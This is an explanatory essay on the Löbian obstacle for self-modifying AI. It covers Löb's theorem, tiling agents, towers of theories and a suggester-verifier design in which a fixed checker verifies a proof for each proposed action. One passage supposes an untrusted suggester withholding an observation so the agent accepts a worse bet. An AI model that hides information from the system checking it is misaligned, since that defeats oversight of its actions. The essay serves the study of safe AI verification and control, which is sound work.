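# Checking a proof of each action instead of trusting a successor AI's reasoning

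## Why a reasoner cannot prove an equally strong successor sound

An AI system can improve itself by changing its own code or by building another system to take over its work. Either way, the result is a successor, and the original system has to decide whether to let the successor run. A strict builder would approve a successor only after proving mathematically that it will behave acceptably. Requiring proof makes some sense because programs are mathematical objects, engineers already prove things about them, and even a small chance of error in each rewrite adds up over a long series of rewrites.

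In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a difficulty with this plan in *Tiling agents for self-modifying AI, and the Löbian obstacle*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the successor reasons from the same axioms as its builder, the builder cannot prove that the successor's conclusions will be true, even when the successor is an exact copy of the builder. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Some people reply that the builder doesn't need such a proof, since a fixed checker could require a separate proof for each action the successor proposes. Löb's theorem rules out less than people sometimes suppose, so judging that reply requires knowing exactly what the theorem rules out.

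### Proofs, provability and soundness

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. There may be infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a given sentence is one of them. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is far stronger and is enough for all ordinary mathematics. Let T be any fixed theory that contains at least elementary arithmetic.

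A proof in T is a finite list of formulas in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure can therefore decide whether any given list is a proof. The procedure tests each line in turn and then stops. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A program can search for a proof of a sentence by generating every possible proof in turn, but it may run forever if the sentence has none. For theories like PA and ZFC, no algorithm can tell in general which sentences have proofs.

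Kurt Gödel coded formulas and proofs as numbers, which lets a theory of arithmetic express facts about them. One arithmetical formula holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a T-proof of the sentence that the second codes. If the second number is the code of φ, adding "there is a number such that" to the front of the formula gives a sentence of T that means "some T-proof of φ exists". Logicians write this sentence as □φ.

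□φ asserts that a proof of φ exists without exhibiting one. T can settle by calculation whether a particular number codes a proof of φ, but □φ doesn't supply a number to check. This matters because the axioms of T do not pin down the whole numbers uniquely. They also hold in structures that contain extra "infinite" elements beyond all the ordinary numbers. In such a structure, □φ can hold because one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for coding a proof of φ, even though no ordinary number does and no actual proof exists. The axioms don't exclude this case, so someone who reasons inside T cannot simply infer φ from □φ.

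Someone reasoning outside a theory T would like to infer that a sentence is true from the fact that T proves it. This inference is reliable if T is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency, which requires only that T never proves both a sentence and its negation. For example, if PA is consistent, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a theory that is consistent but unsound.

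It would be convenient to state the soundness of T as one sentence of T. Alfred Tarski showed that this is impossible, because no formula in the language of T can define truth for that same language. The best available substitute is a separate statement for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ

For each sentence φ, there is a statement that if φ has a T-proof, then φ. Logicians call the collection of these statements a reflection principle, and the question is which of them T can prove.

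### Löb's theorem

The answer came from a question the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952, which was whether sentences equivalent to their own provability are provable. Martin Löb answered three years later that they all are. His paper also contains a more general result, which he credited to an anonymous referee, who was Henkin.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves φ also proves that anything implies φ. So T can prove its own soundness for exactly those sentences that it also proves. A reasoner working in T therefore cannot establish "if I ever find a proof of φ, φ will be true" while leaving φ itself open.

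The derivation is short enough to go through in full. It uses three facts about □, which hold for PA and for any reasonable theory at least as strong:

- Recording: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- Gluing: T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ. (Put a proof of φ next to a proof of φ → χ, and one more step yields χ.)
- Inner recording: T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the recording rule again, now as a theorem of T.

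It also uses Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences. For any φ the method yields a sentence ψ such that T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

ψ is a cousin of the old puzzle sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", with provability in place of truth. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives a proof along these lines:

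1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By recording, T proves □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
3. By gluing, T proves □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). Anyone with a proof of ψ could extend it to a proof of "□ψ → φ".
4. By gluing again, T proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
5. By inner recording, □ψ already gives □□ψ. The middle condition in line 4 therefore comes for free, and T proves □ψ → □φ.
6. The assumption enters here, for the only time. Since T proves □φ → φ, T proves □ψ → φ.
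7. But "□ψ → φ" is the right-hand side of the equivalence. So T proves ψ.
8. By recording, T proves □ψ.
9. Lines 6 and 8 together give φ.

The argument applies to any sentence φ, so a theory that contained □φ → φ for every φ would prove every sentence, including false ones.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let φ be 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the statement "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 has no proof", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then T proves 0 = 1. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

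The argument does not apply to some very weak theories, such as the theory of addition without multiplication, but that theory is much too weak for general reasoning about programs. Proof length also matters, because a working agent searches only for proofs up to some size, and the nine steps produce a proof of φ that is longer than the proof of □φ → φ they start from. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists how much longer it must be as an open problem.

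None of this is a reason to doubt PA or ZFC. The second incompleteness theorem concerns proofs inside the theory itself, and mathematicians can argue for a theory's consistency by other means. Gerhard Gentzen, for example, proved PA consistent in 1936 using an induction principle that goes beyond PA. A person who accepts the axioms of PA also has good reason to accept that PA is sound. But an agent whose code lets it act only on what it can prove in PA cannot use that belief.

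### The parent and the child

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model has a parent, A1, which considers building a child, A0. Both reason in the same theory T. The goal G is a statement about how the world turns out. A0 follows one rule: it takes an action b only after it has found a T-proof that if it takes b, then G. Write b → G for that conditional. The parent follows the same rule, and building A0 is one of the actions open to it, so A1 has to prove that building A0 leads to G. (G should be lenient enough to survive a child that never acts. Otherwise A1 would also have to prove that A0 will find something to do.)

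A1 can read A0's source code, but it is not allowed to work out in advance which actions A0 will choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A successor is usually meant to be cleverer than its builder, and a builder that could predict all of the successor's actions would have little need for it. Under this requirement, A1 can reason about A0's actions only in general terms, with statements that begin "for every action b".

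A1's reasoning then ought to go like this:

1. For every action b, if A0 takes b, then □(b → G). A1 can prove this by inspecting the code, since A0 is built to act only after its search has turned up a valid proof.
2. For every action b, if A0 takes b, then b → G.
3. So if A0 takes b, G comes about.

The step from line 2 to line 3 is elementary logic. The step from line 1 to line 2 is where the argument breaks. To make it, A1 needs

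□(b → G) → (b → G)

for every action b that A0 might take. This is the reflection principle again, with b → G in the place of φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a given b only if T already proves b → G outright. A1 could therefore trust the child's future proofs only about actions whose success was provable in T without them. If that held for every action on the list, any action whatever would achieve the goal and A0's careful search for proofs would be pointless.

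The Löbian obstacle is that A1 cannot conclude that what A0 proves will be true, even though it can prove that A0 will act only on proofs and that those proofs will follow the same rules as A1's own.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) rebuilt the argument for an agent that compares expected utilities, the values of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The agent departs from its default action only if it can prove that the alternative has at least as high an expected utility. Suppose it wants to install a successor with the same design and the same theory T. By Löb's theorem, T proves the reflection statement the agent needs only if T already proves that every possible action, after every possible observation, is at least as good as the successor's default. Such a proof would be undesirable because it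 would make the default the worst possible policy.

In their model, leaving its own code unchanged is also a choice the agent makes, just as a rewrite is, so the obstacle arises even without an exotic redesign. The programmers justified building the agent this way by arguing that it departs from the default only when it has a proof, and that what T proves is true. The agent cannot repeat that argument in T to justify its own next step.

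### Adding the missing axiom

If T does not prove □φ → φ, we cannot consistently add this as an axiom for every φ with □ meaning provability in the extended theory itself. Suppose a theory extends ZFC and includes, for every φ, the axiom that if this very theory proves φ, then φ. Such a theory can be written down, but it proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent and proves every sentence. An agent that relied on it could find a "proof" in favour of any action.

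Fallenstein and Soares give an informal version of the problem, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons: "If I don't press the button now, then at the next step I will either press it or have found a proof that it will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so I can leave it alone now." The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the button never gets pressed.

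In ZFC the crucial inference fails, so the agent cannot justify waiting and presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see an upside in the obstacle, since here the lack of self-trust leads the agent to act. This seems right, and it makes the problem harder than it first looks, because a repair has to provide enough self-trust to allow harmless rewrites but not enough to allow endless delay.

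### Giving each successor a weaker theory

Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about provability in T, but it does not stop a stronger theory from proving a weaker one sound. This suggests avoiding the limit with a tower of theories, each of which proves the one below it sound. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discuss this approach, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example. Let T0 be ZFC. Let T1 be T0 together with all the axioms "if T0 proves φ, then φ", let T2 be T1 together with all the axioms "if T1 proves φ, then φ", and so on. No theory in the tower has an axiom about its own soundness, so the construction is not circular. All of the theories are consistent, assuming ZFC and the existence of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. Such a cardinal is a very large infinite set, and set theorists commonly assume that one exists when they want to show that ZFC itself is consistent.

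If the parent reasons in T7 and the child in T6, the parent can take the missing step, because "if T6 proves b → G, then b → G" is an axiom of T7. By the same argument, the child can approve a grandchild that reasons in T5. Each rewrite, however small, uses up one level, so after seven rewrites the system reasons in T0. The tower has no theory below T0, so this argument cannot justify an eighth rewrite.

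Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites, but never an unlimited number. Logicians can extend the tower to a level called ω, which lies above all the finite levels T0, T1, T2 and so on. A parent at level ω must still give its child a theory from a lower level, and every level below ω is finite, so only finitely many rewrites can follow. Starting above ω does not remove the limit, because the levels are ordinals and any descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

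Each successive descendant can also prove fewer theorems. Goodstein's theorem, for example, states that certain sequences of whole numbers all eventually reach 0, even though they can grow enormous first. PA can prove this for each individual starting number, but Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove the general statement. If the tower is built on PA instead of ZFC, T1 can prove the general statement, because it can prove that PA has a proof for every starting number and it has axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true. A parent that reasons in T1 and builds a child that reasons in T0 can therefore prove a theorem that its child cannot.

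Fallenstein and Soares find the tower unsatisfactory as a solution. They prefer a construction in which the indices increase without end and each theory proves a restricted form of the next theory's soundness.

### How far the obstacle reaches

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Löbian obstacle as forbidding full certification of a successor. That is too broad, because the obstacle applies only when the successor's theory is the same as the builder's or stronger. An agent that reasons in T7 can certify a successor that reasons in the weaker T6.

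Löb's obstacle is also distinct from a limit in the theory of computation, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every genuine improvement to a program and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that consults the gate, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate can still avoid bad updates by rejecting any it cannot verify, though it will lose some good ones. Such caution does not help the agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, which cannot approve even a perfect copy of themselves based on its reasoning.

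Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do not predict that the obstacle will block the development of AI. Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is not a realistic tool for reasoning about the physical world. They study it because it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and because they expect similar problems in frameworks without formal proofs. Some evidence supports that expectation. A system that Paul Christiano and others designed around probabilities, partly to get past Löb's theorem, has the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The obstacle itself may be narrower than these related problems. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) presents it as a problem for agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion, and credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that it does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

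## The case for checking a proof of each action

The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model cannot justify building the child because it has to judge proofs that do not exist yet. It can establish that the child will act only after finding a T-proof, but it has no such proof when it decides whether to build the child. The parent could postpone that judgement by building a child that can only propose actions and must attach the proof it found to each proposal. A small fixed program, the checker, verifies each line of the proof and allows the action only if all of them are valid. The parent then never needs the general statement that whatever the child proves is true.

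### A proof in hand

The notation p : φ means that the text p is a T-proof of φ. Here p is a specific text, which Gödel's coding turns into a specific number. □φ is the weaker statement that p : φ holds for some p.

For every particular text p and every sentence φ, T proves

p : φ → φ

Nogina (2014), in *On a Hierarchy of Reflection Principles in Peano Arithmetic*, shows this for PA by considering two cases.

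- If p is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, since p itself is the proof, and p : φ → φ follows at once.
- If p is not a proof of φ, a mechanical check will find that out. T contains enough arithmetic to carry out the same check, so T proves that p is not a proof of φ. An implication with a false premise holds automatically, and T proves this one too.

Logicians call the result explicit reflection, as opposed to implicit reflection, □φ → φ, which doesn't specify the proof. Running the checker on p shows whether p proves φ, so a program could write out the T-proof of p : φ → φ for any p and φ.

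The argument does not require T to be sound, or even consistent. This makes it very secure but limits the value of the result. For example, T could be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". The one-line text that states this axiom is a valid proof of it in T, and T proves "if this text is a proof that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent". The conclusion is still false, because PA is consistent. Explicit reflection lets a reasoner in T pass from a text to its conclusion, but the conclusion is only as reliable as T's axioms.

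### Why the separate cases do not combine

The implicit statement □φ → φ is logically equivalent to "for every p, if p is a proof of φ, then φ". T proves the conditional for each particular text p, but by Löb's theorem, T proves the universal statement only if it already proves φ.

Each of the infinitely many possible values of p has its own proof of p : φ → φ, but a T-proof is finite, so covering them all in T requires a single argument that works for an unspecified p. Carrying out the two-case argument inside T shows only that "for every p, T proves p : φ → φ". Removing the words "T proves" would require a reflection principle of the kind in question.

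Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, works this out for the case where φ is 0 = 1. Each separate statement is then "p is not a proof of 0 = 1", and if T is consistent, a finite computation verifies it for any given p. The general statement is that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. Yet T can prove that every separate statement is provable, because the following argument can be carried out within T. For any text p, either p is not a proof of 0 = 1, in which case a computation confirms this, or p is a proof of 0 = 1, in which case T is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement about p.

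*On Explicit Reflection in Theorem Proving and Formal Verification* (Artemov, 1999) illustrates the gap with the same odd theory, PA plus "PA is inconsistent". This theory contains all the axioms of PA, so it can use the extra axiom to prove that it is itself inconsistent, which is to prove □(0 = 1). But the theory is consistent, so it contains no proof of 0 = 1. A child that reasoned in it could follow every rule correctly and still report that 0 = 1 has a proof. A parent that acted on such reports could end up doing anything, since everything follows from 0 = 1. Requiring the child to show the proof would prevent this, because the child could never produce one.

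Löb's derivation depends on the same gap. It uses the assumption □φ → φ right after deriving □φ from the supposition that some other sentence has a proof. At that point there is no actual proof of φ to inspect, so explicit reflection cannot replace the assumption and the derivation cannot continue.

### The logic of explicit proofs

The idea of reasoning with named proofs goes back to Gödel. Nogina's companion paper *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs* (2014) traces it to 1938, when Gödel outlined a way of interpreting S4, a modal logic in which "necessarily F" implies F. Gödel's suggestion was to read "necessarily F" as "t is a proof of F in Peano arithmetic". Sergei Artemov later turned this into a full system, the logic of proofs. Besides ordinary propositional logic, it has these principles:

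- Application: if s is a proof of F → G and t is a proof of F, then s · t is a proof of G.
- Proof checker: if t is a proof of F, then !t is a proof that t is a proof of F.
- Sum: s + t is a proof of whatever s proves and of whatever t proves.
- Explicit reflection: if t is a proof of F, then F.

The symbols ·, ! and + stand for operations that build new proofs from old ones. Application and the proof checker are the gluing and inner recording facts behind Löb's theorem, with the proofs named. The logic of □ has no counterpart to explicit reflection and has Löb's principle instead, □(□F → F) → □F.

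Nogina also studied principles that infer P from a premise mixing the two notations. PA can prove every such principle whose premise begins with a named proof, even "u is a proof that P is provable, therefore P". If the premise begins with □, PA cannot prove the principle in general. The weakest of these is "it is provable that u is a proof of P, therefore P", which as a general principle has exactly the strength of "PA is consistent". Each further "it is provable that" at the front gives a strictly stronger principle, though all of them are weaker than □P → P. So a parent that runs the checker on u needs no extra axiom to reach P, but one that relies only on the existence of a proof that u would pass has to assume at least that PA is consistent.

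Artemov had in mind formal verification software whose users want to add new rules of inference and have the system itself confirm that the additions are safe. If they justify the additions through □, each extended system needs a new assumption to justify the next, which produces a series of theories that no one can verify from within. With explicit proofs, the system can do the verification itself, but users must supply the actual proofs of the premises. Artemov observes that these are usually available in practice. A child that has found a proof before proposing an action also has the proof available and only needs to hand it over.

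### Suggester, checker and fallback

Fallenstein and Soares describe an expected-utility agent that works this way. They call its design a suggester-verifier architecture, where the verifier is the checker. The agent has a fallback policy, which specifies a default action for every possible observation, and a suggester, a clever program that the designers do not fully trust. The agent makes each decision as follows:

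1. The agent makes an observation o. The fallback policy names the fallback action for o.
2. The suggester receives o and tries to find something better. It returns either an error value or an action a together with a text p.
3. The checker tests whether p is a valid T-proof of the target theorem, which states that, given o, the expected utility of a is at least as high as that of the fallback action.
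4. If p passes, the agent takes action a.
5. If p fails, or if the suggester returned the error value, the agent takes the fallback action.

The agent takes either the fallback action or an action that T proves is at least as good. So anyone who believes that the theorems of T are true can conclude that the agent always does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

The checker never has to compute an expected utility. A definition of expected utility in the language of set theory is enough, because the proof only has to show that one quantity is at least as large as another. The suggester and the fallback policy, however, must be programs that can run.

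Fallenstein and Soares connect the design to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's aim of building a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". They hope the suggester will make the system beneficial, and they rely on the checker and a modest fallback to protect against destruction. The fallback could be doing nothing, which they call at least unlikely to destroy the world.

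The suggester can therefore be any system, such as a search program, a neural network, or a successor that reasons in a theory far stronger than T. An agent limited to PA could use a suggester that reasons in ZFC, provided the suggester can state its final argument as a proof in PA. This is a large gain over the parent's position in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model.

In pure logic, the worst a bad suggester can do is withhold a good proof, so that the agent misses an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that withholding information can do more harm when the agent reasons with probabilities. A valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, but new evidence can overturn a judgement of probability. Suppose the rule is to accept any bet worth at least $20 on average, and a coin toss pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The bet is worth $30 on average, so it passes. If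 the suggester has seen the coin land tails and doesn't say so, the agent accepts a bet that will pay only $10. The target theorem of Fallenstein and Soares avoids this problem because it includes the observation o and the suggester has no other source of information. The problem would return if the suggester had its own sensors.

Theorem-proving software has used the same division of labour since the 1970s. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) describes the approach of Edinburgh LCF, which Robin Milner and research assistants developed in the mid-1970s. Users can write proof-finding programs as complicated as they like, but only a few primitive rules (eight in HOL, a later system of this kind) can produce an object of the type "theorem". Users do not have to show that their programs are correct, because a mistake in one may make it fail but cannot make it produce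 a false theorem.

Harrison contrasts this with a method in which users prove, inside the system, that the code of a new rule is correct and then run the code without spelling out primitive steps. This second method corresponds to general approval of a successor. Harrison suspects that writing a program whose output decomposes into primitive steps is normally easier than proving the program correct. He is also wary of adding a rule because it looks obviously sound, since in his account experience shows that such rules often turn out to be unsound.

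Harrison quotes a 1991 British defence standard for safety-critical software, which notes that theorem-proving assistants are large programs whose own correctness is hard to demonstrate. The standard recommends passing the finished proof to a separate checker, which could be as short as ten pages of code. Critics of LCF object that reducing everything to primitive steps is too slow for large problems, but Harrison found little evidence for this.

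### Two registers and a suggester

For example, a machine has two registers, memory slots that each hold a number. The goal is to fill them with two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. Success is worth $20, and writing any other pair costs $1,000. The fallback action is to leave the registers alone, which is worth $0, so the target theorem for a pair (x, y) is that writing x and y is worth at least $0.

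Suppose the suggester proposes (2, 6). The attached proof derives 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12 from the axioms of arithmetic. It then uses the definition of the payoff to conclude that writing this pair is worth $20, and finishes with the fact that 20 is at least 0. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and the last line is the target theorem for (2, 6), so the checker accepts the proof and the machine writes the numbers. The checker would accept this proof whether the suggester solved a quadratic equation, tried pairs at random or copied the answer.

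Now suppose it proposes (3, 5). The sum is right, but the product is 15, so writing this pair would cost $1,000. The target theorem is then that −1,000 is at least 0, which T refutes by simple calculation. If T is consistent, no valid proof of the theorem exists, so any text the suggester attaches must contain an error, such as the line 3 × 5 = 12. The checker finds that this line is not an axiom and does not follow from anything earlier, so it rejects the proposal. The registers stay as they are and the machine gets $0.

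The checker has found only that this text does not prove (3, 5) acceptable, not that the pair is bad. It would also have rejected (2, 6) if the suggester's proof had contained a slip, and the machine would have missed out on $20. The checker errs only by rejecting acceptable pairs, which is the right way to err when a mistake costs fifty times as much as a success earns.

Without a checker, the machine would have to rely on the suggester's track record. If the suggester is right with probability q, acting on a proposal earns 20q − 1,000(1 − q) dollars on average, which is positive only if q is above about 98 per cent. With the checker, even a suggester that is right one time in a hundred does no harm and occasionally earns $20.

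### An assistant that thinks but does not act

Weaver reaches the same arrangement by asking what a machine can do with the help of an assistant. A machine M reasons in a theory and may perform some action once it has verified a sentence A. To save time, M builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and sends an alert when it has proved A. When the alert arrives, M can establish that A is provable. Because of Löb's theorem, M cannot infer A from this, so the alert alone does not allow it to act. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the ability M lacks naturalistic trust, meaning trust in a reasoner that M finds in the outside world rather than in its own mind.

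M does have a way out. It can fetch the proof from the assistant and check it line by line, after which it has verified A for itself. Weaver finds this puzzling, since M can tell in advance how the check will come out and has to perform it anyway. For someone who favours per-action checking, it is a modest price. The hard part was finding the proof, and the assistant has done that. (The price is higher if the proof is astronomically long.)

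Weaver also considers letting M act on the alert alone, without checking the proof. Under this rule, whenever a proof of A permits an action, a proof that A is provable would permit it too. The essay *Naturalistic trust among AIs* discusses a version of the rule that also accepts a proof that it is provable that A is provable, and so on for any number of layers. Oddly, M can use the assistant's announcement if the assistant announces A together with the number of layers, but not if it announces only that A holds at some number of layers.

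The essay defends the restriction with a story about a young mathematician who vouches for a surprising theorem because she heard it from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that the advisor reasons exactly as she does and never states a theorem without checking. The advisor heard it from his own advisor, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone has checked the credentials of the person before them, but nobody has proved the theorem. Stating the number of layers prevents this, because the number has to go down with each step back, and when it runs out, someone must hold an actual proof.

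Per-action checking is the strictest rule of this sort because it allows no layers. The person who wants to use the theorem asks the young mathematician for the proof, and she has nothing to show. This makes the demand for a written proof look more like ordinary good practice than a clumsy workaround for Löb's theorem. One commenter on the essay suggested a looser rule, in which anyone in a chain of trust must produce the proof when asked, and someone asks every so many steps. That is closer to how mathematicians behave, but it gives up the guarantee for each action.

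At the end of the paper, Weaver turns to self-modifying AI. To let a second agent act on its own, M has to affirm in advance that every judgement the agent might make will be correct, which Weaver regards as much harder than accepting one particular judgement. One solution is to forbid the second agent from acting and use it only as a theorem-proving assistant, which M already has a way of handling. Weaver suggests that a machine that rewrites itself could similarly be restricted in which parts of its own code it may change. It could replace its proof-finding methods any number of times, but not the checker or the code that carries out actions.

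A reader commenting on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper thought that even this was more than the problem required. The reader argued that the parent needs to demand only that the child take no action without a T-proof that the action is safe, and that it build no agents that lack the same restrictions. The reader conceded that no later generation could ever move to a better basic logic, and asked whether that drawback was too severe.

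Requiring proofs in T is probably not a serious limitation, at least when T is ZFC. The restriction applies only to the proofs that agents submit, so they can think however they like beforehand. ZFC also covers all ordinary mathematics, so agents would lose only the actions whose safety can't be proved even there. However, the comment changes what the parent must prove, without saying so. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's parent has to prove that building the child leads to the goal, whereas the commenter's parent proves only that the new agent has the right restrictions.

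### Where the belief in soundness has gone

Per-action checking avoids the obstacle of Löb's theorem for the agent, because the agent doesn't assert □φ → φ or have to prove that T is sound or consistent. The checker only compares lines of text with a list of axioms and rules, and its verdict is a fact about that text.

Fallenstein and Soares still make their guarantee conditional on our believing that T is sound, meaning that its theorems are true. The designers rely on this belief when they decide to let the checker's verdict control real actions. They reason that if the checker accepts, then T proves the target theorem, and that if T proves the theorem, it is true. The second step is □φ → φ, applied to target theorems. The designers take this step outside T, where Löb's theorem does not forbid it.

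This is a much better place to rely on the belief, because the designers need it only once, when they install the checker. T never changes, so the same belief covers every suggester, and there is no tower of theories to run out. Most people who use mathematics already hold this belief about PA or ZFC.

How much the designers must believe about T depends on the target theorem. In the register example, a finite calculation settles whether the theorem is true. If T proved a false statement of this kind, it would also prove the negation by carrying out the calculation, and so be inconsistent. The designers therefore need to believe only that T is consistent. Similarly, Artemov proves that a system's theorems of the form "t is a proof of φ" are all true exactly when the system is consistent.

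T's consistency is also enough to ensure that a claim it proves about every time step is true, if a calculation can settle whether the claim holds at each step. "The machine never opens the valve" can be such a claim. If T proved it and it were false, the machine would open the valve at some particular step. T would then also prove that the valve opens at that step, so T would be inconsistent.

To trust a proof that something will eventually happen, the designers have to believe that T is sound about claims of this kind, not just consistent. Checking the proof, however carefully, cannot replace that belief. For example, PA plus "PA is inconsistent" is a consistent theory, but it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually succeed. An agent that used this theory as its T, and whose payoff depended on the search ending, could receive a valid proof that waiting was worthwhile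 and then wait forever. Artemov makes the general point that nobody should be more confident in a verified fact than in the system that verified it.

Writing the belief down formally does not remove it either. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a reflection principle for the logic of HOL inside the theorem prover HOL4. Proving HOL sound within HOL needs an extra assumption, which they describe as unavoidable. They reduced this assumption to a more familiar one from set theory, that a certain very large infinite set exists.

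The designers can rely on their belief, which they hold outside T, only as long as they install the checkers themselves. If the suggester proposes building a second agent that has its own checker and acts on its own, building that agent is also an action and needs a T-proof. In *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), one premise of such a proof is that whatever the second agent's theory proves is true. The first agent has to prove this premise in T, and if both agents use the same T, Löb's theorem is again an obstacle.

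## The case that a successor needs general approval

Per-action checking is simplest for an action whose effects end quickly, such as writing two numbers into registers. Most effects of building a successor come from choices the successor makes later. Suppose the suggester proposes sending a factory the design of a new computer, which will run a new program and control its own motors. Once someone switches that computer on, its actions don't pass through the old checker. The old checker can only block the sending of the design, so the proof attached to the design has to cover everything the new computer will ever do.

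This is the main objection to per-action checking. If it is right, a builder still needs to give its successor general approval.

### What the proof of a rewrite must cover

Fallenstein and Soares work through such a proof for an agent with their suggester-verifier architecture. The agent has made an observation o and is considering an action a, which will leave a new policy in charge. The new policy has the same architecture, with its own suggester, checker and fallback. The proof that a is acceptable goes as follows:

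1. The expected utility of a is an average over the possible next observations, weighted by their probabilities, of the value of what the successor then does. (A further term covers the chance that the successor stops working as a machine that observes and then acts.)
2. If the successor took only its fallback actions, this average would be at least as high as the value of the old fallback action.
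3. After every possible observation, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action that its theory proves to be at least as good. The agent can establish this by reading the successor's source code.
4. So after every possible observation, the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback action.
5. So the average in line 1 is at least as high as the average in line 2, and a is at least as good as the old fallback action.

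Lines 1 and 2 are assumptions about the environment, and Fallenstein and Soares require T to prove them. The step from line 3 to line 4 needs the reflection principle for the successor's theory. If that theory is also T, Löb's theorem blocks the step.

For example, suppose two possible next observations each have a probability of 45 per cent, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a breakdown worth 0.5. The old fallback is worth 0.5, and so is the new one after either observation, so line 2 holds. If the successor finds an action worth 0.8 after the first observation and falls back after the second, the rewrite is worth 0.635. If its checker accepted proofs in favour of actions worth 0 after both observations, the rewrite would be worth only 0.05. The designers rule this out because they believe that T is sound, but for the agent to rule it out, it would have to prove in T that whatever the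 next checker accepts is true.

The agent could instead run the successor in advance on both observations. Explicit reflection would then be enough, because the agent would have two actual proofs to check. But if the successor will face billions of situations, its builder would have to list them all beforehand, and the successor would have to do all its work before the builder could approve it.

Fallenstein and Soares find the same difficulty in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it finds a proof that the rewrite is better. The machine cannot approve another Gödel machine that uses the same theory. It also struggles to approve anything else, because it must prove that the alternative is strictly better than carrying on as a Gödel machine. If the theory were inconsistent, a machine that carried on might accept any policy, including, by luck,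 the best one. The theory cannot rule this out, so the machine cannot find the proof it needs.

### The exchange between Steinhardt and Fallenstein

In 2013 Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student who had published on verifying systems with random behaviour, debated with Benja Fallenstein on the forum LessWrong how much the obstacle mattered. Steinhardt thought the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had not thought about the problem concretely enough. People predict their own future behaviour without running into Löb's theorem. Researchers also routinely prove facts about programs, although no algorithm can do this for every program.

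Fallenstein thought the point about programs did not address MIRI's concern. Undecidability results rule out a method that works for every program, but not methods that work for useful classes of programs. MIRI was concerned with a particular argument that an AI would want to make: "This change is safe because my modified self will act only on proofs of safety." To make this argument, the AI has to assume that its own proof system is sound.

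Steinhardt responded with a scheme for safe self-modification. A program repeatedly chooses an action, updates its record of the world and calculates a utility. A modification replaces the routine that chooses actions, and the AI has to verify that from some point on the new routine always yields higher utility than the old one. This is probably undecidable for arbitrary routines, but the AI can pick routines that are easy to reason about. For example, it could sort the states of the world into finitely many groups and record a possible move from one group to another whenever any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. This map includes every move that can happen, and perhaps some that can't. Because the map is finite, an algorithm can decide questions about it.

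For anyone who found this too limited, Steinhardt suggested requiring a proof that each proposed modification is safe. This would exclude modifications that are safe but not provably safe, which did not seem very restrictive to Steinhardt. Steinhardt agreed that the AI could not justify a change merely by saying that its modified self would act only on proofs, and would have to prove that the change itself was safe.

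Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work started from this rule. The objection to the rule was that the AI seems unable to prove the safety of the modifications that matter, not that some modifications are lost. Fallenstein also asked why Steinhardt's first AI would be safe. The natural answer is that it changes itself only when it has a proof that the change is safe, and that a change with such a proof really is safe. Fallenstein thought this was good reasoning, but Steinhardt had called the same reasoning naive when the AI used it about its successor.

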